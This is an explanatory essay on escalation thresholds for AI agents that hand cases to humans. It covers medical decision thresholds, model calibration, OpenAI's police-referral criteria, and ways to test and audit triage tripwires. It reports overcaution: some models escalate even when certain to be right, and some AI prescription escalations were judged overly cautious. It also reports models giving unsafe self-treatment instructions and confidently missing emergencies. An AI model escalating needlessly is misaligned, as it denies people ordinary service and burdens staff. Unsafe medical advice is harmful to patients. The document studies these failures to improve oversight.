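If a miss is 100 times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 1%. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because it already affects $p$. A clinic with sicker patients can keep the same threshold, and more messages will exceed it.

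Doctors have had this rule for half a century. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* credits it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who wanted to know how probable a disease must be before a doctor treats it. In the notation of Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, the treatment threshold is

$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a handover, $H$ is $c$. The benefit $B$ is $M - c$, because the clinic avoids the miss but still pays for the handover. Substituting these gives $c/M$.

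DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, if an agent's estimates are accurate, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to act only when the agent's chance of being right is at least $1 - c/M$. If an error costs four times as much as a handover ($M = 4c$), the agent should be at least 75% sure before it acts. When the target event is the agent's own mistake, its chance of being right is $1 - p$, so this is the medical rule stated as a condition for acting instead of escalating. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* already states the medical rule in terms of expected cost, so the two literatures differ mainly in notation.

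The simple formula assumes that the human always prevents the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues divide by the share of the harm that treatment prevents, and a designer can do the same. If staff reach only half of the urgent patients in time, a handover saves $M/2$ on average and the threshold doubles. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) covers a related case, in which an agent passes work to a stronger model that is right with probability $q$. The agent should escalate when its own chance of being right is below $q - c/M$. If $q$ is 90% and $c/M$ is 15%, it should escalate below 75%, compared with 85% if the stronger model were always right.

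### What each extra catch costs the clinic

Suppose each handover takes a clinician five minutes. Setting A is the tripwire from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Setting B has a lower threshold, which gives 97% sensitivity and 75% specificity. On 20,000 messages, of which 200 are urgent, A produces 2,160 handovers and misses 20 urgent messages, while B produces 5,144 handovers and misses 6.

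| Change | Extra handovers | Extra urgent messages caught | Handovers per extra catch | Worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tripwire to A | 2,160 | 180 | 12 | 60 minutes |
| A to B | 2,984 | 14 | 213 | 1,066 minutes |
| B to handing over everything | 14,856 | 6 | 2,476 | 12,380 minutes |

Setting B is better than A only if preventing a miss is worth more than about 1,066 minutes of a clinician's time, or nearly 18 hours. This comparison applies the threshold formula to a batch of messages. Of the 2,984 extra messages, 14 are urgent, or 0.47%, which matches the ratio of 5 minutes per message to 1,066 minutes per miss.

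Setting B needs an average of about 27 handovers for each urgent message it catches, but that average includes the 180 patients whom A would have found anyway, at 12 handovers each. A vendor who quotes only the average understates the handovers needed for each extra patient B catches by a factor of about eight.

Whether 18 hours is a lot depends on what the clinic counts as urgent. It is very little time to spend on catching a heart attack, but probably too much for a urinary infection that a doctor would have treated the next morning anyway. If the 200 urgent messages include both kinds, one threshold will be wrong for both, and the clinic would do better with two tripwires, each with its own target event and its own value of $M$.

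The threshold is easier to set for the payments agent because its misses can be measured in dollars. Suppose a review costs \$10 and the company loses the whole sum when a payment goes wrong. At the ordinary error rate of 0.2%, a review is worthwhile for any payment above \$5,000. For an invoice with a changed bank account, where the chance of error was 7.4%, the break-even sum falls to about \$135. Calculating the break-even sum is a better way to choose the "set sum" in a severity rule than picking a round number.

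Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the definition of the disease and again in the value of treating it. The payments agent's target event already includes the company's failure to recover the money. If the designer also halves $M$ because the company usually recovers half of its misdirected payments, the designer counts recovery twice and sets the threshold twice as high as it should be.

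### Agreeing on what a miss is worth

Most clinics have no figure for $M$, and getting one by asking people is difficult. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) tested a structured way of asking on 95 postgraduate students who had worked in healthcare. Each group listed the harms of acting needlessly and the harms of failing to act, discussed them, and then divided 100 points among them, with the share given to the harms of acting needlessly taken as the threshold.

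The final thresholds for starting treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis ranged from 50% to 53% across four sessions. For switching patients to second-line HIV treatment, one group set a threshold of 24% and another set 46%, which fell to 42% when its members weighed the harms again. In effect, the first group considered a missed switch three times as bad as a needless one, and the second considered it only slightly worse. When the same students judged written cases of tuberculosis, they would treat at a probability of about 36%. Jacobs and colleagues point out that no gold standard exists, so nobody can say which threshold was right.

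I would expect, on this evidence, that a clinic's managers and its night staff would give different answers too.

A point scale is also too coarse for rare events, since a threshold of 0.47% is less than one point on a 100-point scale. A more usable question for the clinic is "How many needless messages would you open to find one patient we would otherwise miss?" If the answer is 300, the threshold is 1 in 301, or about 0.33%.

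### A middle band for follow-up questions

The agent can also gather more information before deciding whether to keep a message or hand it over. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between.

An agent's test is usually a question to the patient. Suppose a miss costs the clinic 1,500 minutes, so the simple threshold is 0.33%. A follow-up question costs the equivalent of half a minute, the answer reveals 90% of urgent cases, and it clears 80% of the others. The expected cost of asking first is

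$$0.5 + p(0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1500) + (1-p)(0.2 \times 5) = 1.5 + 153.5p$$

Keeping the message costs $1500p$ and handing it over costs 5. Asking costs the least of the three when $p$ is between about 0.11% and 2.3%, and many of the clinic's doubtful messages would fall in that wide range. The calculation leaves out the harm of waiting for a reply. Including it would lower the upper limit, especially at night.

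### What over-triage costs a trauma system

In trauma care, guidance from the American College of Surgeons accepts under-triage of about 5% and over-triage of 25% to 35%, on the view that sending a seriously injured patient to the wrong hospital is a much worse mistake than over-triage.

Those numbers don't transfer to the clinic. If at most 35% of handovers may be needless, at least 65% must be urgent. At a base rate of 1%, that requires a likelihood ratio of 184, and the median likelihood ratio for a recognised cardiac arrest was 55. To meet the cap, the clinic would have to raise its threshold until it missed many patients it would have accepted more needless handovers to find. A ceiling on over-triage makes sense only at the base rate it was set for, whereas a ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a needless handover can be used at other base rates.

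Over-triage is expensive. In *The Cost of Overtriage*, Newgard and colleagues (2013) studied 301,214 injured patients taken by ambulance to 122 hospitals in seven American regions. After adjustment, care in a top-level trauma centre cost \$5,590 more per patient than care in an ordinary hospital. Of the patients who did not meet the field guidelines for a trauma centre, 34.3% went to one anyway, and they accounted for up to 40% of the cost of acute injury care. Following the guidelines could have saved up to \$136.7 million a year in those regions. However, the study measured over-triage against the guidelines, and some of those patients may have needed a trauma centre for reasons the guidelines didn't cover.

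It is less clear whether over-triage also kills people. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties from Terrorist Bombings*, compared past bombings and found that deaths among the critically injured rose almost linearly with over-triage. The proposed explanation is that people with minor injuries fill the hospital, so surgeons reach the critically injured too late. But the comparison covers few events, and a chaotic disaster could produce both over-triage and many deaths without one causing the other.

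Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007) tested the idea with a simulation in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* In their model, more over-triage could accompany either more deaths or fewer, depending on its cause. For instance, more sensitive triage raises over-triage but also finds more of the critically injured. The number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity mattered more than over-triage in every scenario. The simulation can't show what happened in the bombings, but it does show that the correlation alone is weak grounds for tolerating more missed critical injuries.

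The clinic's capacity also matters. Suppose it can spare 200 clinician-hours a month for handovers. Setting A needs 180 and fits. Setting B needs 429, so staff who open messages in order of arrival would get through only 2,400 of the 5,144 by the end of the month. They would reach about 90 urgent patients, half as many as under A, even though B flags 14 more. Sorting the queue by estimated probability would recover most of this loss, but the five-minute figure for $c$ still holds only while staff have spare time, and it leaves out alert fatigue, the loss of attention as needless handovers pile up.

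### The thresholds that models already have

A designer who writes "escalate when unsure" has set a threshold without knowing what it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this implicit threshold for the same eight models whose confidence they tested. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for the type of case it faced (for example, that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan). The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which a line fitted to the model's choices crosses 50% escalation.

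| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

The right-hand column is calculated from the formula. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one by 25 points, while GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano by 38. So a company that swaps one model for another in the same family may change its threshold a lot without changing the instructions.

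None of the finite values is anywhere near what the clinic needs. A miss worth 213 handovers calls for a threshold of 99.5%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to a stated target. An error cost four times as much as an escalation, so the right threshold was 75%, and they counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
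| Costs stated in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, stating the costs has no effect by itself, but this holds only for Qwen. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from one added sentence stating the costs. Both models did best when they were told the costs and had room to reason about them, but GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight.

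Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model then made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were not in the fine-tuning data.

The training taught the model to apply a threshold, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At extreme cost ratios, a figure in that range still leads to the right choice. But at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, performance fell to between 48% and 68%.

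As in the scripted design, the clinic can leave that step to ordinary code, which compares $c/M$ with a probability estimated by the model or a separate classifier. It is harder to make that estimate accurate enough for the comparison to be useful.

### Why calibration matters more than the rule

An estimate is calibrated if, among all the messages given a 2% chance of being urgent, about 2% are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by one point acts when that chance is actually 74%, which makes little difference. With the clinic's 99.5% threshold, the same bias triples the tolerated risk from 0.5% to about 1.5%. Rare and serious events therefore require much better estimates than the tasks in these experiments do.

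Shaikh argues more broadly that improving the estimates helps more than refining the decision rule. He proves that, at the break-even threshold, the extra cost of using imperfect estimates is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't by itself show which improvement helps more.

His simulation is more informative. An elaborate rule that recalculated its threshold at every step reached 96.0% accuracy, and a single well-chosen threshold reached 95.8% with the same amount of computation. When he made 30% of the failing cases look exactly like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Escalations also fell, from 47% of cases to 37%, because the agent was now confident about cases it was getting wrong. The choice of rule still matters, since a cruder formula that ignored the value of waiting for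 more evidence reached only 93.4% and used more computation. But no threshold can catch a failing case that looks safe to the estimator.

Shaikh also ran one small test on real models, in which a small coding model could pass any of 257 programming tasks to a larger one. The small model's estimates of its own success were informative but far from reliable. Given one task it would solve and one it would fail, the estimates ranked them correctly about 76% of the time. Handing over 37% of tasks raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7%. The larger model could solve only 54 of the 97 tasks the smaller one failed, so handing over all 97 would still have left 43 unsolved. A human's failures may overlap less with the agent's than the larger model's did.

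Calibration alone isn't enough either. An agent that gave every message in the clinic's inbox a 1% chance of being urgent would be perfectly calibrated but useless. It would hand over all 20,000 messages with a threshold of 0.33%, and none with a threshold of 5%. Shaikh recommends judging estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), because it penalises both bias and failure to tell cases apart.

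### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

In February 2026 a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured about 25. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. If this was a miss, it happened at the second threshold, where reviewers decide whether to refer a case to the police.

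That threshold required the planning to be both credible and imminent. An attack eight months away is not imminent on any ordinary reading, so reviewers could have assessed the account correctly in June and still not referred it.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. If dangerous users had an independent 50% chance of mentioning each of these, only one in eight would mention all three. According to the letter, OpenAI would refer the account under the newer criteria. The company relaxed the evidence that reviewers need before they conclude that a risk exists, but changed the basic test less. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still refers to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

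One terrible miss isn't enough to show that the old threshold was too high. Judging that would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned whose owners never hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not published that number.

The company did publish a total in October, which Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* as more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the countries, the kinds of threat, the arrests or charges that followed, the number of conversations behind the referrals, or a figure for any earlier quarter. Without outcomes, nobody can calculate the positive predictive value. Calculating sensitivity would require knowing about the dangerous users whom OpenAI did not refer. Without an earlier quarter for comparison, the total doesn't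 show that the looser criteria led to more referrals.

Comparing OpenAI's police referrals with its child-safety reports doesn't help much, because software can match an uploaded image against known illegal ones but can't detect an intention to kill that way. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of police referrals.

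### The privacy case for a high threshold

A needless handover in the clinic burdens the staff, but when a company calls the police, most of the burden falls on the user. Rijo describes one of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. Brazilian authorities held a 36-year-old farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he had allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who says OpenAI supplied only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved his son's life, but if it is false, he may have been detained because the authorities read only his side of the conversations.

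The low base rate makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning serious violence (both figures are invented). A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of everyone else would produce 450 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be planning violence. The rest would include novelists, history students, and frightened or angry people. OpenAI lists fiction, history, politics and personal distress among the ordinary reasons to write about violence.

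Suppose that failing to report an attacker does fifty times as much harm as reporting a harmless person, and that police can stop half of the attacks they hear about. The medical formula then gives a threshold of $1/(1 + 25)$, or about 4%. The detector's flags are correct much less often than that, so sending them straight to the police would do more harm than good. They may still justify review by a trained person, which harms the user much less. Review still does some harm, because a stranger reads a private conversation, and people who know this may stop confiding the thoughts that most need an answer.

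The company may now face the opposite pressure, to report more users. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). People whom the company reports needlessly are less likely to sue, and some may never learn why the police came. A company that counts only its own costs could set a threshold that is too low for its users.

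The privacy argument is stronger against police referral than against milder steps, so each milder step can have a lower threshold. OpenAI can already ban an account and, since July, alert a linked parent when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in late October that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows a fixation on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings. A ban is a poor final step, though, because OpenAI can no longer monitor the account and nobody who could check on the person has been alerted. The Tumbler Ridge suspect had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public.

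## Testing a tripwire and finding the cases it missed

If a clinic learns of its agent's misses only when a patient is hospitalized, it learns too late, and it will never learn of many others. OpenAI also learned too late of the Tumbler Ridge suspect's second account. A designer can look for misses earlier by testing the agent on invented cases, then on past cases, then on live cases that it judges silently while people do the work, and finally on live cases that it handles under supervision. Each test is more realistic than the one before, but mistakes also do more harm.

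### Written vignettes

Vignettes are easy to write, and they can include dangers that have never come up in the clinic. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* has a sensible design. For each of ten urological emergencies, the researchers wrote some cases that needed an emergency department at once and some similar ones that didn't, so a model couldn't pass by reacting to a keyword. Specialists fixed the correct answers before anyone scored a response. Six models answered all 50 vignettes three times, in separate conversations.

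The models chose the correct level of care, out of three, in 89% of responses. But the researchers point out that because 25 of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, a rule that sends everyone to the emergency department would score 50% and miss no emergencies. All of the models' advantage over that rule comes from the 25 cases that weren't emergencies. In the clinic's inbox, where 1% of messages are urgent, the same rule would score 1%.

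The high share of emergencies also inflates the positive predictive value. GPT-5.6 Sol caught every emergency and had a specificity of 96%, and about 96% of its emergency recommendations were right. At the same sensitivity and specificity, it would hand over 992 of the clinic's messages a month, and only 200 of them (20%) would be urgent.

Four of the six models missed no emergencies at all, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If a test of $n$ different cases finds no misses, the highest miss rate $r$ still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, comes from

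$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly } r = \frac{3}{n}$$

For 25 emergencies, $r$ is about 11%. Running each vignette three times doesn't triple $n$, because the 25 emergencies are the same each time, but it does help find cases that the model only sometimes gets wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 gave five wrong answers in 75 runs, spread across three emergencies. It answered correctly in the other four runs of those three, so a single run could have shown no failure on some of them.

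Scoring only the level of care can also hide a dangerous answer. Kimi 3.0 and DeepSeek V4 correctly sent a man with a trapped, swollen foreskin to the emergency department, but their answers also included detailed instructions for forcing it back himself, which both specialists judged unsafe. Of the 900 responses, 28 contained a dangerous error. A clinic should therefore check that its agent handed patients over and also read what it tells them while they wait.

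Vignettes can't show how often the target event occurs or how real patients describe it. Even the answer format can change the score, as the forced-letter trials showed.

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the agent judges old cases without affecting anyone. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, replayed 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki. Physicians had given each patient one of five urgency levels on arrival. Seven models saw the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. The best of them, DeepSeek v3.1, chose the physician's level in 59.4% of cases, and the worst, Grok 4.0, in 34.2%. (The abstract gives a best figure of 61.7%, which is higher than anything in the table of results.)

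Real patients are only one reason these figures are far below 89%. The Greek scale also had five levels instead of three, the models were older, some notes lacked vital signs, and the physicians could see the patient.

A model's score also depends on what it can look up. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, replayed 236 emergency visits in Hong Kong, also using five triage levels. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3 matched the expert label in 54% of cases, close to the Greek result. When the system could also look up the local triage guidelines and 3,000 past cases, it matched in 80%. So a poor replay score for a general model doesn't prove that a better-equipped agent would fail.

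A replay should include unusable answers in its results. Nedos and colleagues excluded between 2.1% and 9.6% of each model's answers, for instance because the model had invented a clinic or broken the required format. DeepSeek had the most answers excluded, and counting them as wrong lowers its agreement from 59.4% to 53.7%. In a live inbox, each unusable answer would leave a patient's message unclassified, so the code should hand those messages to a person.

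Replays also can't test follow-up questions, because the patient who sent an old message or the buyer who placed an old order isn't there to answer them.

### Deciding whether a case needed a human

Wong and Wong's data can be used to compare three reference standards: an expert's label, the patient's later outcome, and what the staff did at the time. Two senior nurses labelled each case using only what was known on arrival, without seeing the original triage decision, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also used hospital records to classify 226 of the patients by what happened next. Of these, 130 were ill enough to need care such as emergency surgery, substantial treatment or a hospital bed.

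The version with guidelines and past cases put no patient whom the experts had labeled urgent in the non-urgent queue. But 6 of the 83 patients it put there turned out to have a serious illness. Both counts can be right, because the expert labels don't reflect what became apparent after arrival.

Staff decisions are the weakest standard to test against. The nurses on duty had put 13 of the 130 seriously ill patients in the non-urgent queue. Scoring a system against their decisions would have counted it as wrong each time it caught one of those 13. The Greek study used this kind of standard, with one physician's decision for most patients and no follow-up, so some of the models' "errors" may have been the physicians'.

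Outcomes can also mislead about whether a handover was needed. If staff catch a heart problem early and treat it well, the patient may go home healthy, which makes the handover look unnecessary. Other patients have no recorded outcome. The outcome analysis excludes ten of the Hong Kong patients because they left before anyone saw them.

### Silent running beside the staff

During silent running, the agent reads live messages and logs what it would do, while staff answer every message as before without seeing the log. Urgent messages arrive at their true base rate, the text includes the usual spelling mistakes and missing facts, and no patient depends on the agent. In a month, the clinic would get a human judgement on all 20,000 messages. If the tripwire flagged 180 of the 200 urgent ones, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 85% to 93%, much narrower than 25 vignettes could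 give.

Staff make mistakes, so a second group of clinicians should reread the messages where the staff and the agent disagree. This group should also reread a random sample of the messages where they agree, because the staff and the agent can miss the same symptom.

The main limit of silent running is that the agent's actions have no effect, so the log can't show whether patients answer its questions, how soon anyone opens a handover, or whether staff become less careful once the agent filters their inbox. The clinic can learn these things only after release, and only if it records them. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025) recommends continuing the record until the user's need is met or the session ends, and including the reason for the handover, the wait and what the human did. If the record stopped at the handover, the clinic would count a patient who then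 waited nine hours as a success.

### Misses that nobody looks for

After release, staff read only the 2,160 handovers, and the agent handles the other 17,840 messages. Staff can still calculate the positive predictive value because they see which handovers were urgent, but they can't calculate sensitivity without knowing how many urgent messages the agent kept.

This problem is called verification bias, and it arises when people mainly verify the cases that a test has flagged. Suppose 5 of the 20 missed patients complain and the clinic never hears about the other 15. The tripwire then appears to have caught 180 of 185 urgent messages, or 97%, when it actually caught 180 of 200, or 90%.

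Clinical researchers find missed cases by following everyone or by starting from the outcome. The Sydney back pain study followed every patient, with or without a red flag. The American Heart Association's main measure for dispatchers starts from confirmed cardiac arrests, so an arrest that the call-taker mistook for a faint counts as a miss. Wong and Wong linked triage decisions to three later events in hospital records: an unplanned move to intensive care within 72 hours of admission, a return visit within 72 hours that ended in admission, and death within seven days.

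Links of this kind can still leave out some cases. In Geneva, ambulance crews assigned the severity scores, so callers who never got an ambulance have no score.

### Auditing the messages the agent kept

The simplest way to look for misses is to reread a random sample of kept messages. Suppose the clinic rereads 300 a month, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. With 20 misses among 17,840 messages, the chance that the sample contains none is

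$$\left(1 - \frac{300}{17{,}840}\right)^{20} \approx 0.71$$

So about seven audits in ten will find nothing. By the earlier formula, finding no misses in a sample of 300 rules out only miss rates above about 1%, or 178 messages. If the agent had kept 178 urgent messages while handing over 180, its sensitivity would be 50%, so a clean audit can't rule out a tripwire that misses half the urgent messages. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 misses, the clinic would have to reread about 2,480 messages, more than the 2,160 handovers its staff already open.

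It can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the 1,000 kept messages closest to the threshold contain 12 of the 20 misses, and the other 16,840 contain 8. The clinic doesn't know these numbers, but they show what different audits of 300 messages would achieve:

| Audit of 300 kept messages | Chance of finding at least one miss | Typical error in the estimated total |
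|---|---|---|
| All chosen at random | 29% | 34 |
| 70 near the threshold, 230 elsewhere | 63% | 27 |
| 200 near the threshold, 100 elsewhere | 93% | 37 |

An audit concentrated near the threshold will almost certainly find a miss for the designer to study. But it estimates the total number of misses slightly less accurately than the plain random sample does, because it includes so few of the other messages. The more even split gives the best estimate, though an error of 27 is still large when the true number is 20. The clinic would need to pool many months of audits to get a useful figure.

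The sample also needs weights. With 200 messages from near the threshold and 100 from elsewhere, each of the 200 stands for 5 messages and each of the 100 for about 168. If the audit finds two misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 10 misses in total. Without weights, applying the rate of two misses in 300 to all the messages would give an estimate of about 119.

It would be a mistake to drop all the messages far from the threshold, because confident errors fall there. The psychiatric chatbots reported high confidence when they missed emergencies.

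Tracing later harm is even more efficient, if the clinic can get the records. Suppose 120 patients whose messages the agent kept went to an emergency department or entered hospital within a week, and their messages include 14 of the 20 misses. Clinicians could reread all 120 messages in ten hours. Each miss they find counts once, because they have read every message in the group. They still need a random sample of the other 17,720 messages, and each message in a sample of 300 would represent about 59.

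Finding 14 misses this way would show that the tripwire caught at most 180 of 194 urgent messages, or 93%. The true rate could be much lower, since some missed patients recover by luck or go to a hospital that doesn't share its records. But the misses found this way are likely to be the ones that matter most.

The clinic should mix the traced messages with messages from patients who stayed well, and whoever rereads them shouldn't know which are which. A reader who knows that a patient had a heart attack will find a warning in almost any message.

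### Utah's staged release

Utah's pilot of AI acne prescribing is a good example of supervised release. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults without an office visit, and severe or complex cases go to a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts the first 500 prescriptions instead of 500 patients, which makes little difference to the arithmetic.

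If the reviewing physicians recognise every serious error, the chance that they will see at least one depends on how common such errors are:

| True rate of serious errors | In the first 100 prescriptions | In the first 500 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A bad system would be exposed within the first 100 prescriptions and a mediocre one within 500. Finding no serious errors in 500 prescriptions rules out a serious-error rate above about 0.6%. The weekly sample catches errors more slowly. If it contained 20 prescriptions, physicians would take five or six weeks on average to see an error that occurs once in 100 prescriptions, and about a year to see one that occurs once in 1,000.

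That may well be enough for acne creams, since the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and a poor choice rarely does lasting harm, but it wouldn't be enough for the clinic's tripwire. Five hundred of the clinic's messages would include about five urgent ones, and a tripwire that misses one urgent message in five would still catch all of them a third of the time. A stage should therefore end after a set number of target events rather than a set number of cases.

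Nolla Health reported before launch that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. An agreement rate is a poor measure of safety unless someone also grades the disagreements, because choosing a different cream and overlooking a skin cancer each count as one disagreement. Utah's earlier pilot uses a system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that reviewers in that pilot do score each disagreement for risk, and that the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next stage.

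Doctronic's early results also show how much a reference standard can change a score. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians found 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. When physicians disagreed with a renewal, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget.

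Physicians checked both the renewals and the escalations, so the figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity, if the 69% applies to all the escalations. Out of every 100 cases, about 19 were appropriate escalations and about 6.5 were renewals that a physician would have held back, which gives a sensitivity of 75%. A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals and often sided with the system, which raised agreement from 91% to 97% and the estimated sensitivity to about 90%.

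The higher figure is hard to accept. Fierce Healthcare describes a second review only for the renewals that the first physician questioned. Reviewing only those cases can only improve the score, because the second physician may overturn a reported miss but has no chance to find one that the first physician overlooked. A fair check would also send the second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved. The physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

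The Utah Department of Commerce has set pass marks for a third company, Legion. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first mark and almost no chance of passing the second. The second group is therefore the stronger test, but physicians review those decisions only after the system has acted, so patients are exposed to its errors while the evidence is being collected.

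According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft Utah law from November 2026 would count review as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Daily or weekly checks afterwards wouldn't qualify. Those checks can measure how well the system performs, but they happen too late to protect the patient whose case the physician is reading.

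### What to ask for before approving a tripwire

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had gone live, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. A reviewer who sees the evidence before launch should ask for:

- the counts of urgent and non-urgent cases that the agent handed over and kept, for the exact model, prompt and code that will run, with unusable answers included;
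- the scores that "always hand over" and "never hand over" would get on the same cases;
- the number of different target events in the test, and the highest miss rate that the result doesn't rule out;
- who decided which cases needed a human, what they knew at the time, and whether they checked kept cases as carefully as handovers;
- results from silent running on the organisation's own cases;
- the audit plan for kept cases, with its sample size, its weights and the records it will use to trace later harm;
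- the results that would move the agent to the next stage, and those that would send it back, both written down before the test begins.

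## What the human does with the handover

A tripwire protects no one until a person opens the message, recognises the danger and does something about it in time. The system's sensitivity is therefore the tripwire's sensitivity multiplied by the share of true alerts that staff act on. The table compares the clinic's settings A and B again, with invented figures for staff attention:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
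|---|---|---|
| Handovers a month | 2,160 | 5,144 |
| Clinician-hours, at five minutes each | 180 | 429 |
| Urgent messages handed over, out of 200 | 180 | 194 |
| Share of those that staff act on | 95% | 80% |
| Urgent patients helped | 171 | 155 |
| Sensitivity of the whole system | 85.5% | 77.6% |

Setting B has the more sensitive tripwire, yet it takes 249 more hours than A and helps 16 fewer patients. To match A, staff using B would have to act on at least 88% of the urgent messages. The loss occurs because staff open every message but start to skim after thousands of harmless ones, which the threshold formula doesn't account for. This is separate from the backlog that builds up when staff run out of hours.

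### A trial of machine alerts for dispatchers

Copenhagen's emergency service tested software that recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did but could only alert them. The software analysed calls and estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that it recognised 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests among 169,049 calls, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

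When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it was determined at random whether the dispatcher saw an on-screen alert. Among the 654 confirmed arrests analysed, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of those with an alert and 90.5% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were no faster with the alerts either.

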